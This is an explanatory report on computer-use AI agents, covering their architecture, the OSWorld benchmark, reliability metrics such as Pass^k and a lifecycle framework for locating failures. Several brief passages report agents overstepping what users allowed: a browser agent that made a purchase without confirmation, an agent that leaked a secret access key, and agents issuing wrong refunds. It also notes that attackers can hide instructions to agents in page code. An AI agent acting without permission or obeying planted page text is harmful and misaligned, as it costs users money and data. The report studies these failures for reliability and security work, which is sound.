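# Reliability and security of computer-use agents in deployment

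## How computer-use agents work

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating software through its interface. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the agent reads the screen, moves the pointer, clicks and types until it judges the task done or gives up. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, by Sager, Meyer and colleagues, similarly defines these agents as systems that take natural-language instructions and control a computer or phone through low-level actions such as mouse clicks and touchscreen gestures. Agents today usually combine a large language model that accepts images as well as text with a harness, the software that supplies the model with observations, executes its actions and imposes limits.

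Computer-use agents are attractive because one agent can operate many different applications. A conventional program communicates with another through an API (application programming interface), a documented set of requests and replies, and someone has to build that connection for each application. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, describes OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra as a way to avoid that work, since it navigates browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications much as a person does. Unlike a recorded macro, which replays the same clicks whatever is on the screen, an agent chooses each step based on what it sees.

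Several companies now sell or give away computer-use agents. OpenAI launched the browser ChatGPT Atlas in October 2025, a few months after Perplexity announced its own, Comet. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is an extension that works in the user's existing browser sessions. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes all three. For desktop work, *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw. In the most recent release, in November 2026, OpenAI added two updated models to ChatGPT Work, Codex and its API (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Google offers computer use to developers through the Gemini API and its enterprise agent platform, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*.

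### One task, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to download September's invoice from a supplier's customer portal and tells it not to pay anything. The browser is open and the user has already signed in.

The harness takes a screenshot and passes it to the model along with the request. The model infers that invoices are probably under "Billing" and looks for that link. Matching the intended target to the right element or coordinates on the screen is called grounding, and a wrong match makes the agent click the wrong thing. The model outputs an action, such as a left click 212 pixels across and 340 down. The harness turns it into a mouse event, the page changes, and the harness takes a new screenshot.

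The screen now shows a table of invoices, with two small icons at the end of each row, one for downloading and one for paying. The agent has to decide whether "September's invoice" means the one issued in September or the one covering September, then click the right icon in that row. There may be no visible change after the click, and the browser may have saved the file silently or blocked the download. A careful agent opens the downloads folder, finds the file and reads the date on it before reporting success, while a careless one reports success without checking.

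Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, write this cycle as a policy:

π(a_t | h_t, o_t, g, c)

The policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The action a_t is what the agent does at step t, such as clicking "Billing". The bar means "given", and the choice depends on the four terms to its right. The history h_t is what the agent retains from earlier steps, and the observation o_t is what it receives at step t, here the latest screenshot. The goal g is the downloaded invoice, and the constraints c are, in this case, "do not pay anything". The policy generally assigns probabilities to actions instead of fixing one, which is partly why two runs of the same task can end differently.

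The formula leaves out the real state of the computer. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, includes it by modelling each task as a partially observable Markov decision process. S is the set of possible machine states, and A is the set of actions. A transition function T: S × A → S gives the state that results from taking an action in a given state, and a reward function R: S × A → [0, 1] scores how well the task went. The agent receives only the partial observation o_t, not the state itself. In a benchmark, R is a script written for the task. Live portals usually have no such script, so the agent has to rely on its own judgement that it has finished.

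### What the agent sees

The observation channel is the form in which the model receives the interface. Screenshots are the most general form because they work for any program that draws on a screen. They also preserve layout and show which window is on top, but they require the model to produce coordinates. Vardanyan, whose paper draws on a year of running a commercial browser agent, found that models often missed the 24-pixel day cells in calendar widgets. In his October 2025 tests, Atlas sometimes needed several minutes to pick a date. Models have since improved considerably. By June 2026, Yuan and colleagues were tracing most failures to causes other than basic control of the interface, although *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) still lists misplaced clicks among the failure modes of current models.

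A browser agent can read the DOM, the page's tree of HTML elements, instead of a screenshot. It can then refer to an element directly rather than guess its pixel coordinates. But the code is long. In one example from Vardanyan, a single text box labelled "Total Weight (kg)" takes more than 100 lines of HTML. The code also contains text that isn't visible on the page, where an attacker can hide instructions.

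The accessibility tree, which browsers and operating systems maintain for screen readers, omits most of this detail. It represents the same text box with two entries giving its role, label and state, and the agent types into the box using a reference number. The tree's quality depends on how well developers label elements, and even well-known form builders have some unlabelled buttons. If the tree is wrong about which element is on top, the agent may click on something behind an open dialog. Applications such as Google Sheets and Figma draw most of their content on a canvas and expose few individual elements to either structure.

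Hybrid designs combine these channels, but researchers disagree about which to favour. Sager and colleagues observe a shift from text to images across the field and recommend vision with low-level control, arguing that it generalises. Vardanyan argues for accessibility snapshots with screenshots added selectively, and reports about 85% success on the 53 challenges of the WebGames test, against roughly 50% for earlier browser agents and 95.7% for people. His system also had better tools and prompts than the earlier agents, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the channel. Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that adding the accessibility tree helped some models and misled others. The stronger argument for structured input is probably that it makes an agent's actions easier to check. A reviewer can understand a log entry recording text typed into the box "Total Weight (kg)", and a harness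 can apply a rule to it, whereas interpreting a click at (300, 540) requires the matching screenshot.

### How the agent acts

With clicks and keystrokes, an agent can reach almost everything a person can reach on a computer. OSWorld's action list has moving, clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing and key combinations, plus three special actions, WAIT, DONE, and FAIL, the last for a task the agent believes impossible. Someone watching can follow each step, but success depends on precise grounding and steady timing. How easily the user can undo a step has little to do with how small it is, since a click on "Confirm payment" may be final while typed text is easy to delete.

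Code and API calls combine many such steps into one. A single shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can rename four hundred files. Chen and colleagues note that these actions are often easier to log than clicks, but that each mistake does more damage, because one call can act directly on files, networks or running programs. The call's effects may also never appear on the screen that the agent or its user is watching.

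Bundled routines fall between the two: an application macro, a tool that fills in a whole form, or a batch of clicks that the model sends together. Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of batching on Claude Opus 4.8. The model fully completed 20.6% of their tasks in about 103 steps each when it batched actions, compared with 18.5% in about 190 steps each when it took one action at a time. Batching reduces steps because the model checks the screen less often, but if the second click in a batch opens an unexpected dialog, the third click lands in it before the model can react.

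An agent that mostly writes code can still be a computer-use agent. In the same study, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, API and file operations, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on those and 37% on the graphical interface. The definition covers both because they worked from screenshots of a desktop, and a terminal window is part of a desktop. GPT-5.5 did well where the software offered structured access and worse where a constraint appeared only in the visible workflow. These profiles rest on one run per model, and Yuan and colleagues treat them as description, not as proof of cause.

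### What sets this apart from calling an API

A program that fetches the invoice through an API requests it by number and gets back either a file or an error code. An agent working from the screen can't rely on such a reply, because part of the true state is hidden from it. The session may have expired, or the supplier may have issued a corrected invoice a minute ago. Current agents do worst when they have to deal with hidden state. On tasks from Yuan and colleagues, scores were lowest when agents had to infer unstated facts, track many items, reconcile conflicting records and notice changes. One such task, an expense claim, requires the agent to recover the employee's details from an old report, match receipts against bank records, and revise its plan when a new email arrives halfway through.

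The screen also mixes content from sources that deserve different amounts of trust. An API reply keeps its data in labelled fields, but a screenshot of a portal page may show the user's account details, a message from the supplier, an advertisement and a stranger's comment, all as pixels. Chen and colleagues call such environments "mixed-trust by default". An attacker who can write anywhere on the page can try to address the agent directly.

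Clicking a small icon can have a large effect, and the icon that pays an invoice can be the same size as the one that downloads it. The effect of a click depends on the user's account and permissions, which the icon doesn't show. Harm can also be hard to notice when the agent does what the user asked. In one of Yuan and colleagues' tasks, an agent uploaded a code project to GitLab, a code-hosting service, and leaked a secret access key in one of the project's files.

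In *A platform-aware survey of execution, verification, and risk*, Wu and Yang (2026) argue that visibility, hidden state and side effects differ so much between web, mobile and desktop that researchers should treat agents on each platform as a separate regime. An agent's good score on browser tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well it will perform on a desktop.

### How OSWorld scores a task

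OSWorld runs real operating systems inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers that software can reset to a saved snapshot. For each task, a configuration file specifies the snapshot, the files to put in place and the windows to open. The agent then works until it outputs DONE or FAIL or runs out of steps. Afterwards, a script collects data from the machine, and a checking function compares it with the expected result. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, the script reads the browser's cookie data and the function checks that Amazon's cookies are gone. The agent receives a score between 0 and 1, and also gets credit for correctly declaring an impossible task impossible.

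The script inspects the final state, so any route to that state counts. It checks only what its author thought to include. If the invoice task checked only that the right file was in the right folder, an agent that downloaded the invoice and also paid it would get full marks.

Scripts can also mark valid solutions as failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges and human reviewers to re-examine 57 OSWorld runs with a recorded score of zero. In eight of them, the agent had found a valid solution that the script rejected. In two others, the task was broken; one asked for the battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery data. Together, these ten runs make up 17.5% of the recorded failures examined. The audit did not look at recorded successes, so it does not show whether the overall scores are too low or too high.

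Scores on the OSWorld benchmark are now near the maximum. In 2024 the best model scored 12.24% and people scored 72.36%. The Decoder's June 2026 comparison lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.4%, and Intelligence Indeed (2026), a Chinese automation company, claims 90.2% for its own Z-Agent in a press release. The company calls this a success rate, but it is 325.59 points divided by 361 tasks, and the fractional total shows that it includes some partial credit. The tasks also never vary. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) lists one fixed snapshot, one goal and one script for each. A high score therefore doesn't show how the agent would do on a slightly different portal or on a second attempt.

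### Current capability

OSWorld 2.0, from June 2026, has 108 much longer tasks. The median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, against roughly two minutes in the first OSWorld. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, all applied to the final state, and these yield two scores that readers should keep apart. Full completion counts a task only when its final score is exactly 1. Partial credit, as *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) defines it, is the average score over all 108 tasks. Yuan and colleagues report both, with a limit of 500 steps:

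| Model | Full completion | Partial credit | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (batched) | 20.6% | 54.8% | about $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (batched) | 18.2% | 48.9% | about $34 |
| GPT-5.5 (batched) | 13.0% | 49.5% | about $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | about $22 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | about $7 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored nearly the same on partial credit, but Opus 4.7 finished clearly more tasks. Full completion matters more to most users, because an expense claim with the wrong amount is still wrong even if the rest is correct. Completion rates fall sharply on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20 to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but every model that Yuan and colleagues plotted fell to zero on tasks that take more than 163 minutes.

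Newer models have higher reported scores. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for that model at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRadar reports 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI does not specify whether its figures measure partial credit or full completion. They seem much more likely to be partial-credit scores, because they would then continue from GPT-5.5's 49.5%, whereas full completion would have had to jump from 13.0% to 65.7% in a single model generation. If so, the newest models have probably passed 20.6% on full completion, but these figures don't show by how much.

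Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that Astra fills in forms and moves through web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026). Astra's time of forty minutes, compared with a human median of 1.6 hours, supports his claim, although OpenAI's timings come from simulations.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's partial-credit score was 5.5 points above that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra was scored on all 122 tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 on 113. Yuan and colleagues note that graphical software is the primary tool in only 34% of the test's public tasks, so the lead is fairly weak evidence of how well the models operate a screen.

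## Reliability as distinct from capability

An agent that downloads an invoice today may fail on the same page tomorrow. Benchmark scores rarely show how often this happens, since most come from one run per task or from an average over several runs. A user deciding whether to let an agent do this job unchecked has to distinguish four concepts.

Capability means the agent can succeed at a task. Reliability means it succeeds each time it tries. Robustness means it still succeeds when conditions change, such as when a supplier writes dates in another format or a user words the request differently. Security means it holds up against an adversary, who picks the conditions most likely to make it fail.

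A recorded macro is reliable while the portal stays the same, but it isn't robust, because it breaks when the supplier moves a button. An agent can be robust without being secure. It might cope with 99 of 100 redesigned portals, but an attacker could build a page that copies whatever made it fail on the other one. Attackers can also keep trying. If an attack works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, fifty attempts give about a 92% chance that at least one works. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, test agents under natural variation and accidental faults but not under attack, so a good result on their tests is no evidence of security.

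The line between reliability and robustness is harder to draw, because it depends on what counts as the same conditions. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) compares desktops that software reset to a clean state one minute apart, and finds that their first screenshots differ in clocks, tray icons, cursor animation and notifications. No two runs on a desktop begin from the same image, so in practice reliability has to mean success across differences that a user wouldn't think worth mentioning. A clock that is one minute later is clearly such a difference, but a new time zone is arguable.

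### Measuring repeated success

Two similar-looking measures capture opposite things. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and Pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, each averaged over tasks. If an agent runs each task n times and succeeds c times on a given task, the estimates for that task are:

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Pass^k is the share of those choices that contain only successes, and Pass@k is the share that contain at least one success.

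Suppose an agent runs three tasks ten times each and succeeds 10, 8 and 3 times.

| Successes in ten runs | Pass^1 | Pass@3 | Pass^3 | Pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

There are 120 ways to choose three runs out of ten. For the task with eight successes, 56 of them contain only successes, so the probability that all three runs succeed is 0.47. Only two runs failed, so every choice contains at least one success and Pass@3 is 1. A developer can report 90% or 33% for the same agent, depending on the measure.

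The average of 0.70 doesn't determine the other scores in the table. An agent that succeeded in seven of ten runs on every task would also average 0.70, but its Pass^3 would be 0.29 and its Pass^10 would be zero. An agent that always solved 70% of its tasks and never solved the others would score 0.70 on every measure. Its owner could find out which tasks it fails and avoid assigning them to it.

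Mark Chen and colleagues used Pass@k in 2021 to evaluate models that write code. It suits that task because a programmer can generate ten versions, run the tests and keep the one that passes. But in a live account, an agent's failed attempts also have effects. If an agent is asked to download an invoice and pays it by mistake, a later attempt that only downloads it doesn't reverse the payment. Yao and colleagues introduced Pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, to measure how consistently agents succeed.

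Pass^k needs many runs to measure reliability on a single task with much precision. At 95% confidence, ten straight successes rule out only failure rates above about 26%, and three rule out only rates above about 63%. Pass^k also counts a run as a success when the grader misses an error, so an agent can make the same mistake in every run and still have a perfect Pass^10.

An agent's average pass rate can stay the same between runs even when its results on individual tasks change. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on single interface components such as date pickers and sliders, and reports two runs of 278 tasks with four models. GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots alone, passed 52.5% of the tasks in each run, but 48 tasks (17.3%) changed outcome. Since the totals match, 24 went from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass. The model passed 122 tasks in both runs,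 a Pass^2 of about 44%, and passed about 61% in at least one run (Pass@2). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also working from screenshots, scored 77.0% in both runs, while 13.7% of its tasks changed outcome.

One run was enough to compare models, because no model's average changed by more than 1.4 percentage points between the two runs and the main rankings stayed the same. But a user can't tell from one run whether an agent will operate a particular slider correctly the next time.

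### What makes the same agent succeed and fail

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, looked for the causes of such changes on OSWorld. They began with GPT-5 in Agent S3, a harness from earlier work by several of the same researchers, and ran it ten times on each task. The agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once (Pass@10) and about 36% in all ten runs (Pass^10). It therefore succeeded in some runs and failed in others on roughly 42% of tasks, almost twice the 22% it never solved.

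They then changed one condition at a time and gave each model three runs per task. In their formal model, unlike OSWorld's original one, an action leads to a probability distribution over next states instead of one fixed state, because the machine can respond differently to the same click.

Paired tests compare each task with itself under the old and new conditions. McNemar's test looks only at tasks that an agent solves in all three runs. If b tasks join that group under the new condition and c tasks leave it, the statistic is:

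χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose 30 tasks join and 10 leave. The net gain is 20 and χ² is 10, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If 110 join and 90 leave, the net gain is still 20, but χ² is 2, so chance could easily explain it. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test picks up smaller changes, such as a task going from one success in three to two. It ranks the tasks by how much their success counts changed and checks whether the gains outweigh the losses.

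#### Randomness in the model and on the screen

A language model normally samples each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution, so an obvious remedy is to switch the sampling off. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always take its likeliest token, and used inference software whose results don't depend on which other requests the server is handling. In a further condition, the model also wrote one plan from the instruction and the first screenshot, and followed it in every run. They tested three small models, and the table gives Pass^3 for each.

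| Model | Normal sampling | Deterministic | Deterministic with a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.222 | 0.166 | 0.219 |
| OpenCUA | 0.125 | 0.180 | 0.188 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.152 | 0.205 | 0.169 |

Deterministic decoding reduced the number of tasks Qwen solved consistently by a net 20, but increased it by 20 for OpenCUA and 19 for UI-TARS. All three differences were statistically significant. With a fixed plan, Qwen returned roughly to its original level and OpenCUA kept its gain. UI-TARS's reported net gain of 14 tasks with a fixed plan deserves less weight because the Pass^3 figures imply a gain of about six.

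Even with no sampling, none of the models gave fully consistent results across runs. UI-TARS succeeded in 29.0% of single runs but solved only 20.5% of tasks in all three runs. The remaining variation most likely comes from the screen. *GUI-HARVEST* explains that a slow page or an unexpected dialog can change what the same click does, and each new screenshot then affects the next decision. In one of its examples, two runs match for four steps, diverge at the fifth and end with opposite scores.

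Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues directly tested how changes to the screen affect three stronger models. They kept one of the three ordinary runs of each task and repeated the other two on desktops with changes such as a different dock position, cursor size, icon theme and time zone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost a net 20 consistently solved tasks, a statistically significant drop. GPT-5 lost 10, which chance could explain, and Kimi 2.5 lost one. Kimi was already inconsistent on an unchanged desktop, so it had fewer consistently solved tasks to lose.

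#### Instructions, feedback and plans

The largest gains came from telling the agent more about the grader's criteria. The table gives each model's Pass^1 and then Pass^3, with the cosmetic changes included for comparison.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 0.576 / 0.454 | 0.702 / 0.612 | 0.508 / 0.357 |
| Cosmetic changes | 0.561 / 0.416 | 0.675 / 0.557 | 0.516 / 0.355 |
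| Clarified instructions | 0.681 / 0.576 | 0.731 / 0.673 | 0.555 / 0.382 |
| Retries, told only "failed" | 0.645 / 0.557 | 0.732 / 0.668 | 0.623 / 0.496 |
| Retries with feedback | 0.730 / 0.632 | 0.774 / 0.706 | 0.727 / 0.634 |
| Clarified, plan from earlier runs | 0.710 / 0.618 | 0.713 / 0.632 | 0.567 / 0.435 |
| Clarified, plan revised once | 0.725 / 0.651 | 0.730 / 0.662 | 0.563 / 0.424 |

GPT-5 clarified each task's instruction by reading the grading script and adding whatever the script checked but the instruction left out. One original instruction was to append "one entry" for the researcher Yann LeCun to a spreadsheet. The clarified version names the file, the Google Scholar profile and the six columns to fill, and the success rate on that task rose from 0% to 100%. The researchers corrected 25 of the 361 rewritten instructions by hand, because 20 had become impossible and five gave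 the answer away. One became impossible because GPT-5 misread the grading function and wrote an instruction to darken an image that the user wanted brighter.

An agent that failed could retry up to five times. After each failure, it received either only a notice that it had failed or a short explanation from a simulated user, a language model with access to the grading information. One task was "Make Times New Roman the default Font". GPT-5 changed the default for the open document, the simulated user explained that the setting should apply to all documents, and the second attempt succeeded. Kimi gained most from such feedback, with a net 100 more tasks solved in all three runs.

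These retry figures aren't comparable with figures from ordinary runs, because one "run" now contains up to six attempts and something outside the agent reports each failure. In the invoice example, nobody would report the failure until the supplier complained. The retries therefore show how much an agent could gain by asking the user during the task, provided the user knows the answer and notices the mistake.

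Plans drawn from earlier runs gave mixed results. A model compared an agent's successes and failures on the same task and wrote guidance for the next attempt. GPT-5's Pass^3 rose from 0.576 to 0.618 and then to 0.651 after a revision, while Claude's fell from 0.673 to 0.632 before mostly recovering. The researchers suspect that Claude often solved tasks by writing code, whose effects the comparing model couldn't see in the screenshots. They also told that model which runs had succeeded, which a deployed system would have to work out itself.

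### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues use the word "reliability" more broadly than this report does. They surveyed engineering practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power and identified four dimensions of reliability, which they split into twelve measures. Only one dimension, "consistency", is close to what this report calls reliability. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

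| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the task's success rate |
| | Action mix | 1 minus the average difference between runs in the types of action used |
| | Action order | 1 minus the average edit distance between the runs' action sequences |
| | Resources | Falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
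| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected tool failures, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | The same ratio with changed data and tool formats |
| | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a successful task has higher stated confidence than a failed one |
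| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared error of stated confidence |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of violations, where any occurred |

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because averaging would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1%.

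The paper tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks with five runs per task. GAIA has 165 questions that require web research, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The airline part of τ-bench was cut from 50 tasks to 26 because the rest had errors. Neither benchmark tests the operation of a graphical interface. The agents worked through tool calls, such as database queries and web searches, and the paper describes no control by screen or mouse. Problems with grounding, timing or unexpected dialogs would add to any failures it measured.

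Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Recent models were clearly better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their average success rate. On GAIA, however, they got no better at telling which of their answers were wrong, which users need to know when deciding what to double-check. Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was refunding or charging the wrong amount.

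Robustness to faults and to changed formats was close to the maximum, but rewording the instructions still made several models perform worse, mainly on GAIA. The test's design may partly explain the good result for faults. The test injects a fault into 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode the software around the tool then retries up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. At those rates, a lasting failure reaches the agent in only about 2% of calls.

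The outcome measure treats consistent failure the same as consistent success, so an agent that fails every task every time scores a perfect 1. In the three-task example above, the scores are 1, 0.36 and 0.16, with an average of 0.51. An agent that improves from one success in ten to nine in ten on a task scores 0.64 both times. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more. That may be right, but some of the smaller models' advantage could come from consistently failing tasks.

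Rabanser and colleagues also apply their measures to known incidents, including one in which OpenAI's browser agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They conclude that compliance tests could have exposed the weakness before release. This is plausible, but they matched the measures to the incidents after the fact, and nobody had run those tests on Operator beforehand.

### Whether better models will become reliable

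The argument that the problem will persist as models improve has four steps, some stronger than others.

An agent's average success rate only loosely limits how often it succeeds on every repeated run of a task. The best claimed OSWorld scores are now about 90%. Over ten runs, that average is compatible with a Pass^10 (the share of tasks completed in all ten runs) of 0.90 if the failures always fall on the same tasks, and of zero if every task fails once.

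One claim about incentives is that developers work to raise the score they report, which is usually an average or the best of several attempts. Rabanser and colleagues observe that calibration and safety have improved while consistency hasn't, which would fit a difference in what companies train for. They say they can't confirm this because the training methods are secret.

The next step in the argument is that the causes of variation don't disappear as ability grows. Screens will still load at different speeds and instructions will still be vague. A stronger model may also have more possible strategies, some more fragile than others. The experiments with deterministic decoding give this some support, but they used only small models.

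As agents improve, users will give them longer tasks, where small failure rates compound. Guan and colleagues calculate that if a task has five critical interactions, each with an independent 80% chance of success, the whole task succeeds about 33% of the time. By the same reasoning, a task of a hundred steps needs about 99.9% reliability per step to succeed nine times in ten. This calculation is too pessimistic for steps that an agent can undo, because real agents can notice and repair mistakes, but it is about right for irreversible steps such as clicking "Confirm payment".

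Rising averages don't guarantee reliability, but the OSWorld data show that the two are related. Dividing Pass^3 by Pass^1 gives the share of single-run success that persists across three runs. For the six models under normal conditions, that share rises in the same order as their success rates, from 55% for OpenCUA, the weakest, to 70% for Kimi 2.5, 79% for GPT-5 and 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rabanser and colleagues call their dimensions of reliability "independent of raw capability", which is too strong for consistent success on these tasks. They accept that a model with perfect accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but reply that no current model is near that point on realistic tasks and that benchmarks get harder as models improve.

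The remaining gap matters less when a person checks the agent's work. An agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten can be acceptable for writing drafts if someone reviews every one, but it is unacceptable for sending payments unattended.

### Ambiguous tasks and faulty graders

The agents may be more consistent than these numbers suggest, because some of the tests may be flawed. Some OSWorld instructions have several sensible readings, and earlier audits found scripts that reject valid solutions. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues describe one task that asks for five addresses in a document, while the grading script accepts exactly three. Another task asks the agent to turn off "Dim screen when inactive". Claude did so, but the script was checking a different setting, which controls how long the computer waits before it counts as idle. The simulated user's feedback then led Claude to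 change that setting, and the benchmark recorded a success. A real user would probably have preferred the first attempt.

However, a faulty grader doesn't necessarily make an agent look inconsistent. If the script rejects a valid solution every time, the task counts as a consistent failure, which lowers measured capability but doesn't affect how many outcomes vary between runs. Outcomes vary only when the agent interprets the task differently across runs. When the instruction is ambiguous, this is also a problem for users, who might get a comment on a slide one day and speaker notes the next.

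The results with clarified instructions give a rough idea of how much ambiguity contributes to inconsistency. The gap between Pass^1 and Pass^3 is a fair measure of inconsistency. After clarification, it shrank from 0.122 to 0.105 for GPT-5 and from 0.090 to 0.058 for Claude, but grew from 0.151 to 0.173 for Kimi. Ambiguity therefore explains perhaps a third of the gap for Claude, less for GPT-5 and none for Kimi, even though the rewritten instructions followed the graders closely. Most of GPT-5's improvement came from a higher single-run success rate.

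Rabanser and colleagues compared agents' results on all 50 airline tasks of τ-bench with their results on the 26 sound ones. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy and improved calibration, since agents no longer lost marks for being confident about correct answers. Consistency did not reliably improve. The sample is small and the tasks have no graphical interface, but the result is similar to OSWorld's.

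### Repeated runs of newer models

GPT-5 is over a year old, so its 36% is weak evidence about the agents that companies now sell. The 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026. The newest models still showed only modest outcome consistency, with no dependable improvement across the two benchmarks. *Exploring LLM Agent Designs and Interaction Modalities for Scientific Visualization* (2026) found the same gap between the two measures in a specialised field. Several agents reached a high Pass@k given enough attempts, but Pass^k fell quickly for every model. The agents built for that field were more consistent early on but reached a lower maximum, so a buyer may have to choose between consistency and range.

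*GUI-HARVEST*, published in October 2026, has the most recent figures for desktop work. Depending on the model, 11.8% to 20.4% of tasks scored zero in one of three runs and above zero in another. The OSWorld results are loosely comparable. A task that changes outcome over three runs has either one success or two, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap of 0.090 implies that 13.5% to 27% of its tasks changed outcome, and GPT-5's gap implies 18% to 37%. The *GUI-HARVEST* range is somewhat lower, which may reflect real progress, although the models and test conditions differ. It also leaves out some inconsistency, because where a benchmark gives partial credit, a task that the agent finishes in one run and half finishes in the next scores above zero both times.

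## Where a failure starts and where it shows: the architecture-lifecycle framework

Metrics such as Pass^10 measure how often an agent fails, but an owner who wants fewer failures also has to decide what to change. If an agent pays an invoice that it should only have downloaded, the company that trained the model, the team that connected it to the portal and the supplier that redesigned the page last week may each have contributed. Chen and colleagues propose a framework for sorting such cases. It is based on the difference between failure origin, the stage at which the condition that enabled the failure entered, and failure manifestation, the stage at which the failure becomes visible.

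### Three layers and four stages

The framework combines three layers of an agent with the stages of its lifecycle. Perception builds a picture of the current state from screenshots, page code and tool output. Decision chooses the next step and must keep to the user's goal and limits. Execution turns that choice into a click, a command or an API call that takes effect with the user's permissions. The layers need not be separate modules, but Chen and colleagues note that it is harder to tell a vision error from a reasoning error when one model handles everything from screenshot to click.

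The lifecycle has four stages. During creation, developers train the model and decide which actions it can take. Deployment connects the model to real accounts, files, tools and permissions so that its outputs have effects, a step called authority binding. Operation covers live runs. Maintenance deals with drift, meaning changes to the model, the interface or the surrounding tools after release that can invalidate earlier tests.

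| Stage | What it shapes | Pressure on perception | Pressure on decision | Pressure on execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Learned habits and the action vocabulary | What the model learns to trust on a screen | How cautious it is and how it splits up tasks | Which actions exist and how broad they are |
| Deployment | Connections to accounts, tools and permissions | Which observation channel it receives | Which memory and policy checks join the loop | Which permissions its plans can use |
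| Operation | The live run | Stale, missing or deceptive content | Whether it stays on task, keeps to limits and checks its work | Delay between a decision and its effect |
| Maintenance | Whether earlier assurance still holds | Redesigned or translated pages | Recovery logic and policies that get worse after an update | Extensions and permissions that change |

Chen and colleagues chose four stages because fewer would hide differences that matter for repair. If creation and deployment were one stage, an engineer couldn't separate bad behavior learned in training from excessive permissions granted at release. Combining operation with maintenance would similarly confuse problems that develop over a long run with faults introduced by an update.

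How much each stage matters depends on the setting. The framework describes three common settings, or "deployment archetypes". Research agents built for benchmarks have narrow authority and repeatable tasks. Consumer assistants work inside people's browsing, messaging and office software, where they can reach real accounts. Self-hosted gateway agents stay reachable through persistent channels such as chat, keep memory for longer and draw on registries of tools. Clicking the wrong icon lowers a benchmark score in the first setting, but it can lose the user money in the second. In the third, an outsider's message may have started the task. Chen and colleagues use OpenClaw to illustrate the gateway type, but they rely on public descriptions and did not verify its internal workings.

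### Assigning a failure to a stage

The framework assigns a problem to the earliest stage at which it materially entered or at which someone could still have constrained it. A problem belongs to creation if its main source is training data, objectives or the action vocabulary, and to deployment if its main source is decisions about tools, permissions, sessions or observation channels. It belongs to operation if its main source is how a run unfolds under uncertainty, and to maintenance if its main source is a change after release.

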